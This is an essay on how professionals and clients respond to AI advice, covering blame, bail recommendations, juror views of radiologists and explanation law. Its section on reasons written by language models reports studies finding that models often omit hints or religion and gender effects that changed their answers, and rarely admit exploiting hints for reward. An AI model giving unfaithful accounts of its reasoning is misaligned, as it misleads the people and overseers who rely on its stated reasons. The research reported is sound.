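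### When following the AI looks like weakness

The economist David Almog ran two experiments on whether people use AI less when others can see them using it. The first, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), was online and gave participants no financial reason to care about the observer's opinion. In it, 220 US residents sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and truck. After each choice, they saw the recommendation of an AI they knew was 85% accurate, and they could switch to it if it differed from their answer. They earned a $5 bonus if their final answer for one randomly chosen image was correct.

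Everyone then had to join a short video call to find out whether they had won the bonus. Half of the participants knew from the start that the researcher on the call would also compare their use of AI with the average participant's. The comparison could not affect their pay, and the researcher was a stranger. Even so, this group switched to the AI's answer on 39.5% of the images, compared with 44.0% in the other group, and had a final accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 80.9%. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected the comparison said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 who did not.

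Almog estimates that the answers these participants kept in place of the AI's were right only about 25% of the time. They rejected advice with 85% accuracy on an extra 4.5% of the images. For this to lower their overall accuracy by 2.7 points, their own answers to those images had to be 60 points less accurate than the advice. The estimate is rough because the AI was probably less accurate than usual on images where people disagreed with it.

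In a larger field experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, to do the same image task for $10 each. They knew that 30% of them would be invited back at double the pay, partly on the basis of a human resources specialist's scores. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to favour those likely to be most accurate in another session of the same task, again with AI.

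| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Disagreements in which they switched | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The small difference in workers' accuracy before they saw the AI's answer could easily be due to chance. Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but they did not become more accurate or better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog simulated workers in the first group ignoring a random 14% of the recommendations they had followed, their gain from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the workers whose AI use was visible.

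To find out what the workers were afraid of, Almog let them choose whether a sentence added to the public feedback on their Upwork profiles would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. In the first group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of workers who expected the feedback to reveal whether they used AI more than average. These workers had also read that heavy use of AI might concern future employers, which may have made them worry more, but the message did not specify which quality employers would doubt.

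The workers had some reason to worry, because they penalised AI use in others. Almog asked 93 of the workers who returned for a second job to score 20 other workers. They saw each person's accuracy and use of AI, and could earn more by giving high scores to people who would be accurate in the second job. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by 1 point on average, while an extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. This penalty would make sense only if, among equally accurate workers, those who had used AI more went on to do worse.

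In Almog's model of the task, such a penalty can distort decisions. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below the AI's accuracy, κ. If the evaluator's penalty for using AI matters as much to her as a loss of λ in accuracy, she should switch only when her confidence is below κ − λ. With an AI that is 85% accurate and the penalty of 0.36 that the returning workers applied, she would keep her own answer whenever she was more than 49% sure of it.

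Half of the workers whose AI use was visible also knew that the specialist had heard about their strong records on Upwork. This was meant to reassure them, but they used the AI just as little as the other half. Some later said that hearing about their records had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

Every worker was less accurate than the AI before seeing its answers, so using it less was likely to make their results worse. But a loan officer who has private information, or who follows the system without thinking, might make better decisions if she felt some pressure to show independent judgment. It is also unclear who feels the pressure most. In the online experiment, only non-white participants reduced their use of AI, but the field experiment, with twice as many people, found no difference by ethnicity.

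Professionals may face similar disapproval. Almog cites a study in which physicians rated colleagues who relied on generative AI as having weaker clinical skills. Managers may be able to counteract this disapproval. Almog also describes a study in which managers encouraged child protection workers to consult an AI tool in team meetings, and the workers and the tool did well together. The managers' approval may have removed the stigma, but the workers were also trained on what information they had that the tool lacked, which could explain the result equally well.

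### When a recommendation changes who gets the blame

The fear of blame can have the opposite effect. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as refusing a loan and granting it. Let c₁ be the cost of playing safe unnecessarily and c₂ the cost of taking a risk that goes wrong. The person should take the risk if the chance of a bad outcome is no higher than

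c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

Suppose, as before, that a repaid loan earns the bank €8,000 and a default costs it €40,000. The officer should lend if the risk of default is at most 8,000 / 48,000, or 16.7%. But a default after she has ignored a warning may also bring an audit or a reprimand. McLaughlin and Spiess add this personal cost, Δ, to the cost of the mistake, so the threshold becomes

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

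If being blamed would feel to her like losing €32,000, the threshold falls to 8,000 / 80,000, or 10%. Suppose that, knowing about the roadworks, she puts the baker's risk at 12%. She will refuse him even though she thinks the loan would be good for the bank and the system is wrong about him.

A recommendation to take the risk could also reduce the blame if the outcome is bad. If the system recommended lending, and the officer therefore felt a default as a loss of only €20,000, she would lend at any default risk up to 8,000 / 28,000, or 28.6%. She would approve some loans that she expected to lose the bank money.

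Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looked for this kind of protection in Kentucky's bail decisions. A checklist scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, with 0–5 counted as low, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. A court officer phoned a judge with the facts of the case, which could include the risk level but not the score. The judge then decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

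In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring did not change. Judges could still require money by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk". If recommendations influence judges only by conveying a prediction, this one should have changed nothing, since judges could already hear the risk levels.

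But decisions did change. Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. Relative to high-risk defendants, the share of lenient decisions (those that required no money) for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. To separate the two effects, Albright measured how sharply lenient decisions increased at the two boundaries between risk levels. The recommendation changes only at the boundary between moderate and high.

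| Boundary | Increase in lenient decisions on the lower-risk side, before the law | The same increase, after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the increase before the law was 80% as large as the increase after it. Albright concludes that judges had been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. At the other boundary, some of the 6.2 points may therefore have come from judges using the risk levels in the remaining 20% of cases, and the recommendation accounts for the rest. The label "moderate" instead of "high" could raise lenient decisions by at most 6.5 / 0.80, or 8.1 points, so its use in those remaining cases could account for at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The effect of the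 recommendation is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges were lenient in only 16% of cases just above the boundary, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by roughly 30–40%.

As a further check, Albright looked at defendants accused of minor offences who had a score of 0. Judges could see without any label that these people were low-risk, but lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%.

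These results show that the recommendation changed decisions without giving judges a new prediction. Albright did not measure blame, so we cannot tell whether it was the reason. Judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. They may also have learned something about what "moderate" meant from hearing that the state considered a moderate risk low enough for release, although this would hardly explain the change for defendants with a score of 0.

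Some evidence does suggest that judges respond to the risk of blame. Judges in New York have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) also found that judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, which widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same scores. One possible reason is that these judges expected the recommendation to give them less political protection.

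A bank or court could mistake an increase like Kentucky's for growing trust in the algorithm. Such an increase could still improve decisions if the recommendations are good, since Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in another city did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. But Kentucky's recommendation also reflected a choice about how many people to release. To match the judges' existing rate of lenient decisions, the state would have had to set the cut-off at about 4 instead of 14.

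McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation, especially when its prediction is uncertain. An officer who receives no recommendation cannot be blamed for ignoring one, so she is free to act on what she knows. The bank loses some information in those cases, but it may gain more from her private information.

### What mock jurors hold against a radiologist

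Experiments with mock jurors give more direct evidence about blame. In one, participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then sided with the radiologist or the patient suing. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, the researchers compared cases in which the radiologist used no AI, the AI also missed the problem, or the AI found it. Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) report further results.

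| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | About a third | 56.4% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are false | Not significantly different from no AI | 73.1% |

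Participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found the problem, which Bernstein, one of the researchers, calls an "AI penalty". McLaughlin and Spiess's model includes this extra penalty for ignoring a warning. But when the AI had also missed the problem, participants who were not given the error rates were about as likely to side with the patient as when there was no AI, so the AI's agreement did not significantly protect the radiologist. The judges in Kentucky may have expected more protection because their recommendation came from the legislature.

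Knowing the AI's error rates made participants more lenient, though less clearly in the cancer case. If only 1% of an AI's "normal" results are wrong, a bleed it misses is probably hard to see. If half of its alerts are false, a radiologist has more reason to disagree with one. But the other half are real, so a patient whose scan triggers an alert is at high risk, and the radiologist should examine that scan with particular care.

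A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether procedure matters when the outcome is the same. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who went to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. An AI marked the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist missed the bleed. Doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent brain damage.

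In one version of the case, the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had marked it, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. In the other, the radiologist read the scan twice, first without the AI's result and then with it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) puts the difference at almost 50%.

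The double reading had not helped the patient, so participants were rewarding the radiologist for a procedure that looked careful. Double reading may also be better in practice, since physicians in the dermatology study resisted wrong advice better when they had formed an opinion first. But if a hospital adopted it mainly to win lawsuits, the second readings could become something nobody takes seriously.

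In both experiments, the participants knew that the radiologist had missed something. A radiologist who expects to face such jurors has a reason to act on every alert, but neither experiment included patients who had unnecessary tests or treatment as a result. The participants also read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and decide together.

### Bank customers who want a person involved

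Customers may care more about whether a person was involved at all than about whether a professional used AI. Yang and colleagues found that savings-bank customers followed investment advice more readily when a banker had the final say.

The researchers trained an AI to assess personal loans as investments. It predicted defaults with 73% accuracy. Then 27 bankers assessed some of these loans, saw the AI's risk ratings and gave their final recommendations. These matched the AI's recommendations in 70% of cases and were about as accurate.

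In autumn 2021, the researchers approached customers at two branches and gave them €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. For some customers, chosen by lottery, one of these decisions counted for real money. Each customer decided first alone and then again after receiving advice. One group received the AI's advice, one received a banker's advice and knew that the banker had used AI, and one received the same banker's advice without knowing about the AI. The analysis covers 130 customers.

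For four of the loans, the AI and the banker gave identical advice. Customers followed it in 79.2% of cases when they knew it came from a banker with AI, and in 68.3% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the advice and in customers' first decisions. The gap was larger for riskier loans.

Customers did not follow the banker more when they knew about the AI, which suggests they did not think the two together gave better advice than either alone. A later online experiment pointed instead to emotional trust in the adviser. Yang and colleagues suggest that a human adviser may be comforting partly because someone shares the responsibility for a bad result. This would make customers similar to judges, who may also want to share the blame.

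The German loan consultants who hid their tool's reasons were afraid of looking unnecessary. In this experiment, a banker who admitted to using AI lost no significant influence, but with only 42 and 43 customers in the two groups, the researchers could have missed a moderate loss. The groups also received different descriptions of their adviser. Customers who knew about the AI saw how accurate it was, while the others read about the banker's experience and financial stake in giving good advice.

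### When an AI corrects the expert in front of the client

Clients sometimes see an AI catch an expert's mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects clients' trust in the expert and in the AI. They recruited 157 people online and showed them a simulated meeting in which an academic adviser helped them plan their courses for a semester. The participants could not check the adviser's guidance.

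In half the versions, the adviser at first did not notice that a chosen course was not allowed. The adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check the plan, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Every participant got a valid schedule in the end.

Participants who had seen a mistake rated the adviser as less expert, less honest and less well-meaning, and were less willing to return. Trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it caught the mistake. The loss of trust in the adviser did not differ significantly between advisers who had asked for the AI's help, received an automatic warning or worked without it. The loss tended to be smallest with automatic warnings, but this could be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to rule out modest effects.

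Clients can reasonably trust an adviser less after a mistake, but an adviser whose mistakes go unnoticed may be no better. Clients who see every correction may therefore prefer an adviser who hides corrections or whose mistakes nobody catches. Advisers who want to keep clients' trust have a reason to run the AI's checks where clients cannot see them. The AI in this experiment was always right when it intervened, so the results do not show how clients would react to a false alarm.

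In a medical follow-up experiment, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine they were patients having an ultrasound scan for a deep-vein blood clot. The participants watched a technician who either worked without AI, asked an AI for help, or had an AI monitor the scan automatically. Across the two experiments, mistakes lowered trust in the human expert, but trust in the AI changed much less.

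In the medical experiment, however, participants rated the technician as more expert when the AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician asked for its help or worked without it. This fits the fear of the workers in Almog's study that relying on AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment. Asking for help may give that impression, but automatic monitoring doesn't reveal any doubt because it checks every scan.

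Research from 2013 found that patients thought less of physicians who used computerised diagnostic aids. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which relying on computerised decision support led to less favourable evaluations, whereas asking for advice sometimes made people seem more competent.

The 2013 finding no longer looks like a general rule. Participants in the medical experiment thought more highly of a technician whose work an AI monitored, and the savings bank's customers followed a banker's advice about as readily whether or not they knew about the AI. But neither experiment repeated the original comparison, since the technician produced a scan for someone else to interpret and the banker was not giving medical advice. Patients may still think less of a physician who uses an AI to make a diagnosis, because they may see diagnosis as the part of the job that depends most on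 the physician's own judgment.

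## Whether the reasons passed on are true and sufficient

The German loan consultants who masked their tool's output knew they were inventing reasons. An honest officer can still give the baker a false reason, because the one on her screen may be wrong. If she believes it and passes it on, she sends him away to fix something that had little to do with his refusal.

### Two explanations of one score

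Suppose the bank's system uses only two facts, whether an applicant's sales fell last year and whether the business account was overdrawn:

estimated risk of default = 10% + 20 points if sales fell + 4 points if the account was overdrawn.

Half of all applicants had falling sales. A quarter had an overdraft, and all of these also had falling sales, so the two facts are correlated. The average estimate is 21%. The baker has both problems, so his estimate is 34%, 13 points above average. The officer wants to know how much each fact contributed to the 13 points.

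SHAP divides a prediction among the facts behind it, which requires estimating what the system would predict if one fact were missing. Most models cannot run with a missing input, so the software fills the gap, either with values from randomly chosen applicants or with a value inferred from the remaining facts.

| How the software fills the gap | Credit to falling sales | Credit to the overdraft |
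|---|---|---|
| Values from randomly chosen applicants | 10 points | 3 points |
| Values inferred from the other fact | 5.5 points | 7.5 points |

When the software infers the missing fact, the overdraft alone gives 34%, because every overdrawn applicant also had falling sales. Falling sales alone give 32%, because half of the applicants with falling sales had an overdraft. The overdraft adds 13 points when it comes first (from 21% to 34%) and 2 points when it comes second (from 32% to 34%), an average of 7.5. Falling sales add 11 points when they come first and nothing when they come second, an average of 5.5.

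Both rows are correct. Random values show how the formula uses each fact, while inferred values show how much each fact reveals about the score. With inferred values, the overdraft therefore gets credit for the falling sales that always accompany it. But the officer sees only a ranked list of reasons and can't tell from it which kind of values was used.

If the bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 25% and she tells the baker that the overdraft was the main reason, he may pay it off, apply again and be refused again with an estimate of 30%. She may also decide that the roadworks don't matter, although ignoring the fall in sales would lower his estimate to 14%.

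Real systems use many more facts, and the software that explains them usually has to approximate. LIME's answer, for example, depends on which cases count as similar to the applicant's and how well its simple model fits them. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites experiments in which people who saw such explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do with a new case. If the explanations had conveyed how the system worked, those predictions should have improved.

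### Models whose calculation can be read

A bank that used the two-fact formula could print it for the officer. She would see that falling sales add 20 points and an overdraft adds 4, and she could work out what would happen if either changed. The bicycle-rental model in Bohlen and colleagues' experiment was readable in this way.

Buijsman notes that studies comparing readable and opaque models have not found a clear trade-off between readability and accuracy, although people often assume one exists. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 publications, reports Rudin's view that opaque models do not necessarily predict better, and that many owe their high scores to overfitting, which means learning quirks of the test data that don't recur elsewhere. A bank with ordinary financial records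 therefore has good reason to try a readable model first. A hospital has less choice with X-rays, because a calculation over thousands of pixels has too many steps to follow, and few of them mean anything to a doctor.

A readable model can still predict badly. The 20 points for falling sales may be based on data from a few unusual years, or on records that leave out everyone the bank refused. Printing the formula guarantees only that the officer passes on the rule the system applied.

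### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation of why it would refuse the baker, but there is no formula on the screen to check it against. Researchers test such explanations by changing something in the question and seeing whether the written reasoning mentions what they changed.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models' written reasoning acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. Rewarding the models for correct answers during training made them acknowledge hints only modestly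 more often, and the improvement soon levelled off. When training led models to exploit the hints for reward, their reasoning acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test with 12 openly available models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models changed their answers to match it in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on which hint was used.

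| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These figures are not clear evidence of progress since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, but Young attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counted as acknowledgement. Classifying the same 10,276 cases differently gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%.

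By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their working text in about 87.5% of cases, but in only 28.6% of cases in their final answers, which professionals are most likely to read. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This result is more worrying for professionals because a doctor who sees only the final answer could miss an influence that the working text records plainly.

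*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps when testing ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option 74–85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

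The researchers also asked each model to quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning, then blacked out those parts one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. The other 90% of the steps could still be true, since a good doctor who used three clear signs to diagnose a disease would reach the same diagnosis if any one of them were missing. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting single steps can miss such combinations. However, deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which would be odd if the models had used the quoted parts as their reasoning described.

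*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 medical exam questions and found that correct answers often had less faithful reasons than incorrect ones. The same caution applies here, because easy questions may contain more clues than a model needs. Even so, a doctor can't treat a correct diagnosis as evidence that the reasons given for it are true. She can't find out by reading the reasons closely either, because an explanation can be complete and medically correct without having caused the answer, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out. Testing an explanation therefore means changing something and seeing what happens to the answer.

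In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on loan decisions. They gave seven language models up to 2,500 invented loan applications, in pairs meant to differ in one respect. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application, explaining that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other, explaining that his good credit outweighed the same debts. It did not give religion as a reason in either explanation.

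Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.7 to 2.8 points, usually without mentioning gender in their reasoning, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone. These effects are small, and some individual decisions change by chance, so only the imbalance across many pairs shows that religion or gender mattered. The debts probably mattered too, but an officer who told a refused applicant that the reason was his debts would leave out a fact that might have changed the result, and she would have no way of knowing that.

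Such gaps also appear without planted hints or altered applications. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

A false reason can also discredit a correct answer. Barot describes a 2024 study of a model that diagnosed patients from medical images. The model was sometimes more accurate than physicians, but it often misdescribed the images in its justifications. A doctor who notices the error may reject a correct diagnosis.

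The loan officer could test a stated reason herself if the bank let her rerun an application. If the stated reason is the fall in sales, she could enter the previous year's sales and see whether the system still recommends refusal. She would need to repeat the test several times with a language model, because its answers vary. She would still learn only about the facts she thought to change.

### What the law requires

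The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in February 2025 in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because the agency's automated assessment rated her credit standing as too low. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, states that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

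The judgment requires an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A company does not have to hand over its algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and if it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the matter can go to closed proceedings. The CJEU also suggested that it may be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. The bank could tell the baker that his estimate would have been 14% without the fall in sales and 30% without the overdraft. This avoids having to decide how much each of several correlated facts contributed to the estimate.

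The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but this can include loans that an officer decides. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains that, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The baker can therefore probably demand an explanation of his score if his bank's officers nearly always follow it, but his claim under this rule may be weaker if they exercise real judgment, even though the score still influenced them. The GDPR also protects individuals and not companies, so he is better placed if he borrows in his own name.

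Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of the decisions that the GDPR leaves out. People significantly affected by a decision that relies on most kinds of "high-risk" AI system can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements, even if a human made the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk.

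It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, in 2026 the EU postponed the main obligations for these systems to 2 December 2027. These obligations are in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

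The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has long required lenders to explain credit refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit to a person or small business must give specific reasons or, in some cases, tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones and must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Telling an applicant that they did not reach the required score is not enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the rule, stated that lenders must meet these requirements even if their algorithms are too complex to explain. Agencies can withdraw such guidance, but the duty comes from the statute.

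The official commentary on Regulation B also accepts more than one method of choosing the main reasons for a low score. For example, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. In the two-fact example, this puts the baker's falling sales first, at 10 points, and the overdraft second, at 3. Software that attributed more of the low score to the overdraft than to the falling sales would produce a different list, and the bank would struggle to defend that list as equivalent.

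US law treats medical software differently. Under a 2016 statute, software that supports a clinician's decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images, so tools that mark mammograms and chest X-rays do not qualify. If a tool fails any condition, the Food and Drug Administration can regulate it as a device and require evidence that it is safe and effective, so the regulator's check can in effect replace the clinician's.

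The reasons that the German consultants invented would not satisfy any of the credit rules. For example, a consultant might blame a customer's credit history when the tool's page listed his income as the reason.

| Rule | What the customer can obtain | Why the invented reason falls short |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | On request, how the system used his data | The system did not apply the principle he was told about |
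| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | It conceals the AI's role and replaces a main element |
| US credit rules | Specific principal reasons, in a notice or on request | It is not a reason for which the lender refused him |

The European rights depend on the customer asking, and a plausible invented reason makes him less likely to ask. A US notice could reveal that the consultant invented a reason, because it would contradict what she told him. An officer who repeats a false reason in good faith causes the same practical harm, and the US accuracy requirement applies even if she believed it. The lender is responsible for giving accurate reasons, so it has to test its explanation software as well as its predictions.

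### Whether explanation is needed at all

Some philosophers think that these duties are misguided and that professionals may use an opaque system if tests show it is reliable enough. London, the best-known defender of this position, argues that doctors already work this way. They prescribe drugs such as lithium without fully knowing how the drugs work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Insisting on explanations could push hospitals towards less accurate tools and lead to missed diagnoses.

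Blackman and Veerapen report two objections to the comparison with drugs. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it acts on the brain, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. With an opaque AI diagnosis, she may not know which facts about the patient led to it. Drug trial results also carry over to new hospitals better than AI trial results do. One model outperformed eye specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

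Blackman and Veerapen reply that the Thai failure calls for better testing and fuller information about the training data, since a system that explains itself can also fail in a new place. They are right about that case, because explaining each prediction would not have fixed the lighting. But the case for opaque tools then depends on tests that many users don't have. A drug trial follows both patients who received the drug and patients who did not, whereas a bank doesn't learn how the applicants it refused would have repaid. Several of the radiology tools that Lebovitz and colleagues studied had been tested mainly for agreement with other radiologists. The comparison with drugs supports opaque tools only if they have passed something like a drug trial, and few of the tools in these studies had.

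Another argument is that people are opaque too. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that irrelevant features can unconsciously influence how scientists classify things, yet others can have good grounds for trusting them. The bail judges who reacted to unrelated arrests were probably influenced unconsciously too. The argument shows that we can trust someone's accuracy without a full account of what happened in their mind. It is weaker support for leaving the baker without reasons, because he can give the loan officer a new fact, such as the date the roadworks ended, and ask whether it changes her mind.

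*Justifiability and AI* (2026) separates the reasons that moved a decision-maker from the reasons that make a decision right. It argues that a model can be trusted without an explanation if its use is justifiable. A bank could defend its refusals this way if applicants with high scores do default often. But the baker may accept the policy and still think the bank has made a mistake about him. If someone left a zero off his income, justifying the whole system will not reveal the error.

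But he does not need the system to have reasons in the human sense. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that opaque models cannot supply such reasons, because only a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns can have them. It recommends treating the output of explanation methods as an account of causes. A correct account of the causes is enough to catch the missing zero.

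Buijsman argues that even if only results matter, an accurate tool does not guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without AI, but only 53.9% of the time with an AI that was 86% accurate, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with an 85% accurate AI did worse than those with a 75% accurate one because they made less effort.

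These results show that testing the tool alone is not enough, but not that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds of explanation make little difference. He thinks this is because they fail to make the system understandable, so the studies provide little evidence about what real understanding would do. That may be right, but the argument then depends on a few more favourable studies. In one, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that later became less accurate. People given explanations relied on it less from the start, so its decline could affect them less. If the chatbot had stayed accurate, the same caution could have led them to fewer correct answers.

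Other philosophers hold that people are owed reasons even if the results are no better. Vredenburgh, whom Buijsman discusses, bases this on a right to informed self-advocacy, because people need to know how decisions about them work so they can plan for them and challenge mistakes. Publishing a system's purpose, error rates and biases would help people object to the system as a whole, but would not tell the baker what to dispute in his own case.

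Blackman and Veerapen think many such arguments treat every use of opaque AI as if the AI made the decision alone. A doctor can combine an unexplained result with an examination and other tests, and a patient can consent to treatment after learning its likely benefits and harms. This works best when a professional offers something the person can decline. The baker has nothing to consent to, because the bank has refused him. Without a reason, he can't correct an error or improve his chances next time.

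### Keeping the explanation with a person

Buijsman argues that organisations can use opaque tools and still give people reasons, as long as a human can explain the decision, even if nobody can explain the tool. In his view, they should therefore avoid systems that output the decision the professional has to make, such as a recommendation to refuse a loan, and use AI for a different task.

One of his examples is a sepsis tool that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of telling the doctor whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor can then explain her diagnosis from the test results, which she knows how to read. Another comes from a breast-screening study in Sweden, where one radiologist and an AI read the scans independently and the clinic called a woman back if either found something suspicious. In a third, a health insurer's system automatically pays claims with a high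 enough score. Employees examine the rest without AI assistance, so a person decides every rejection and can give reasons for it.

Under the proposal, the professional has her own explanation to give, so she doesn't have to guess how the system reached its prediction or invent a reason. But moving the AI to an earlier stage does not remove its influence. If the sepsis tool fails to suggest a test, the doctor's explanation may be honest but lack the most important result. In the screening study, a person could explain the follow-up tests to a woman whom only the AI had flagged, but not why she needed them.

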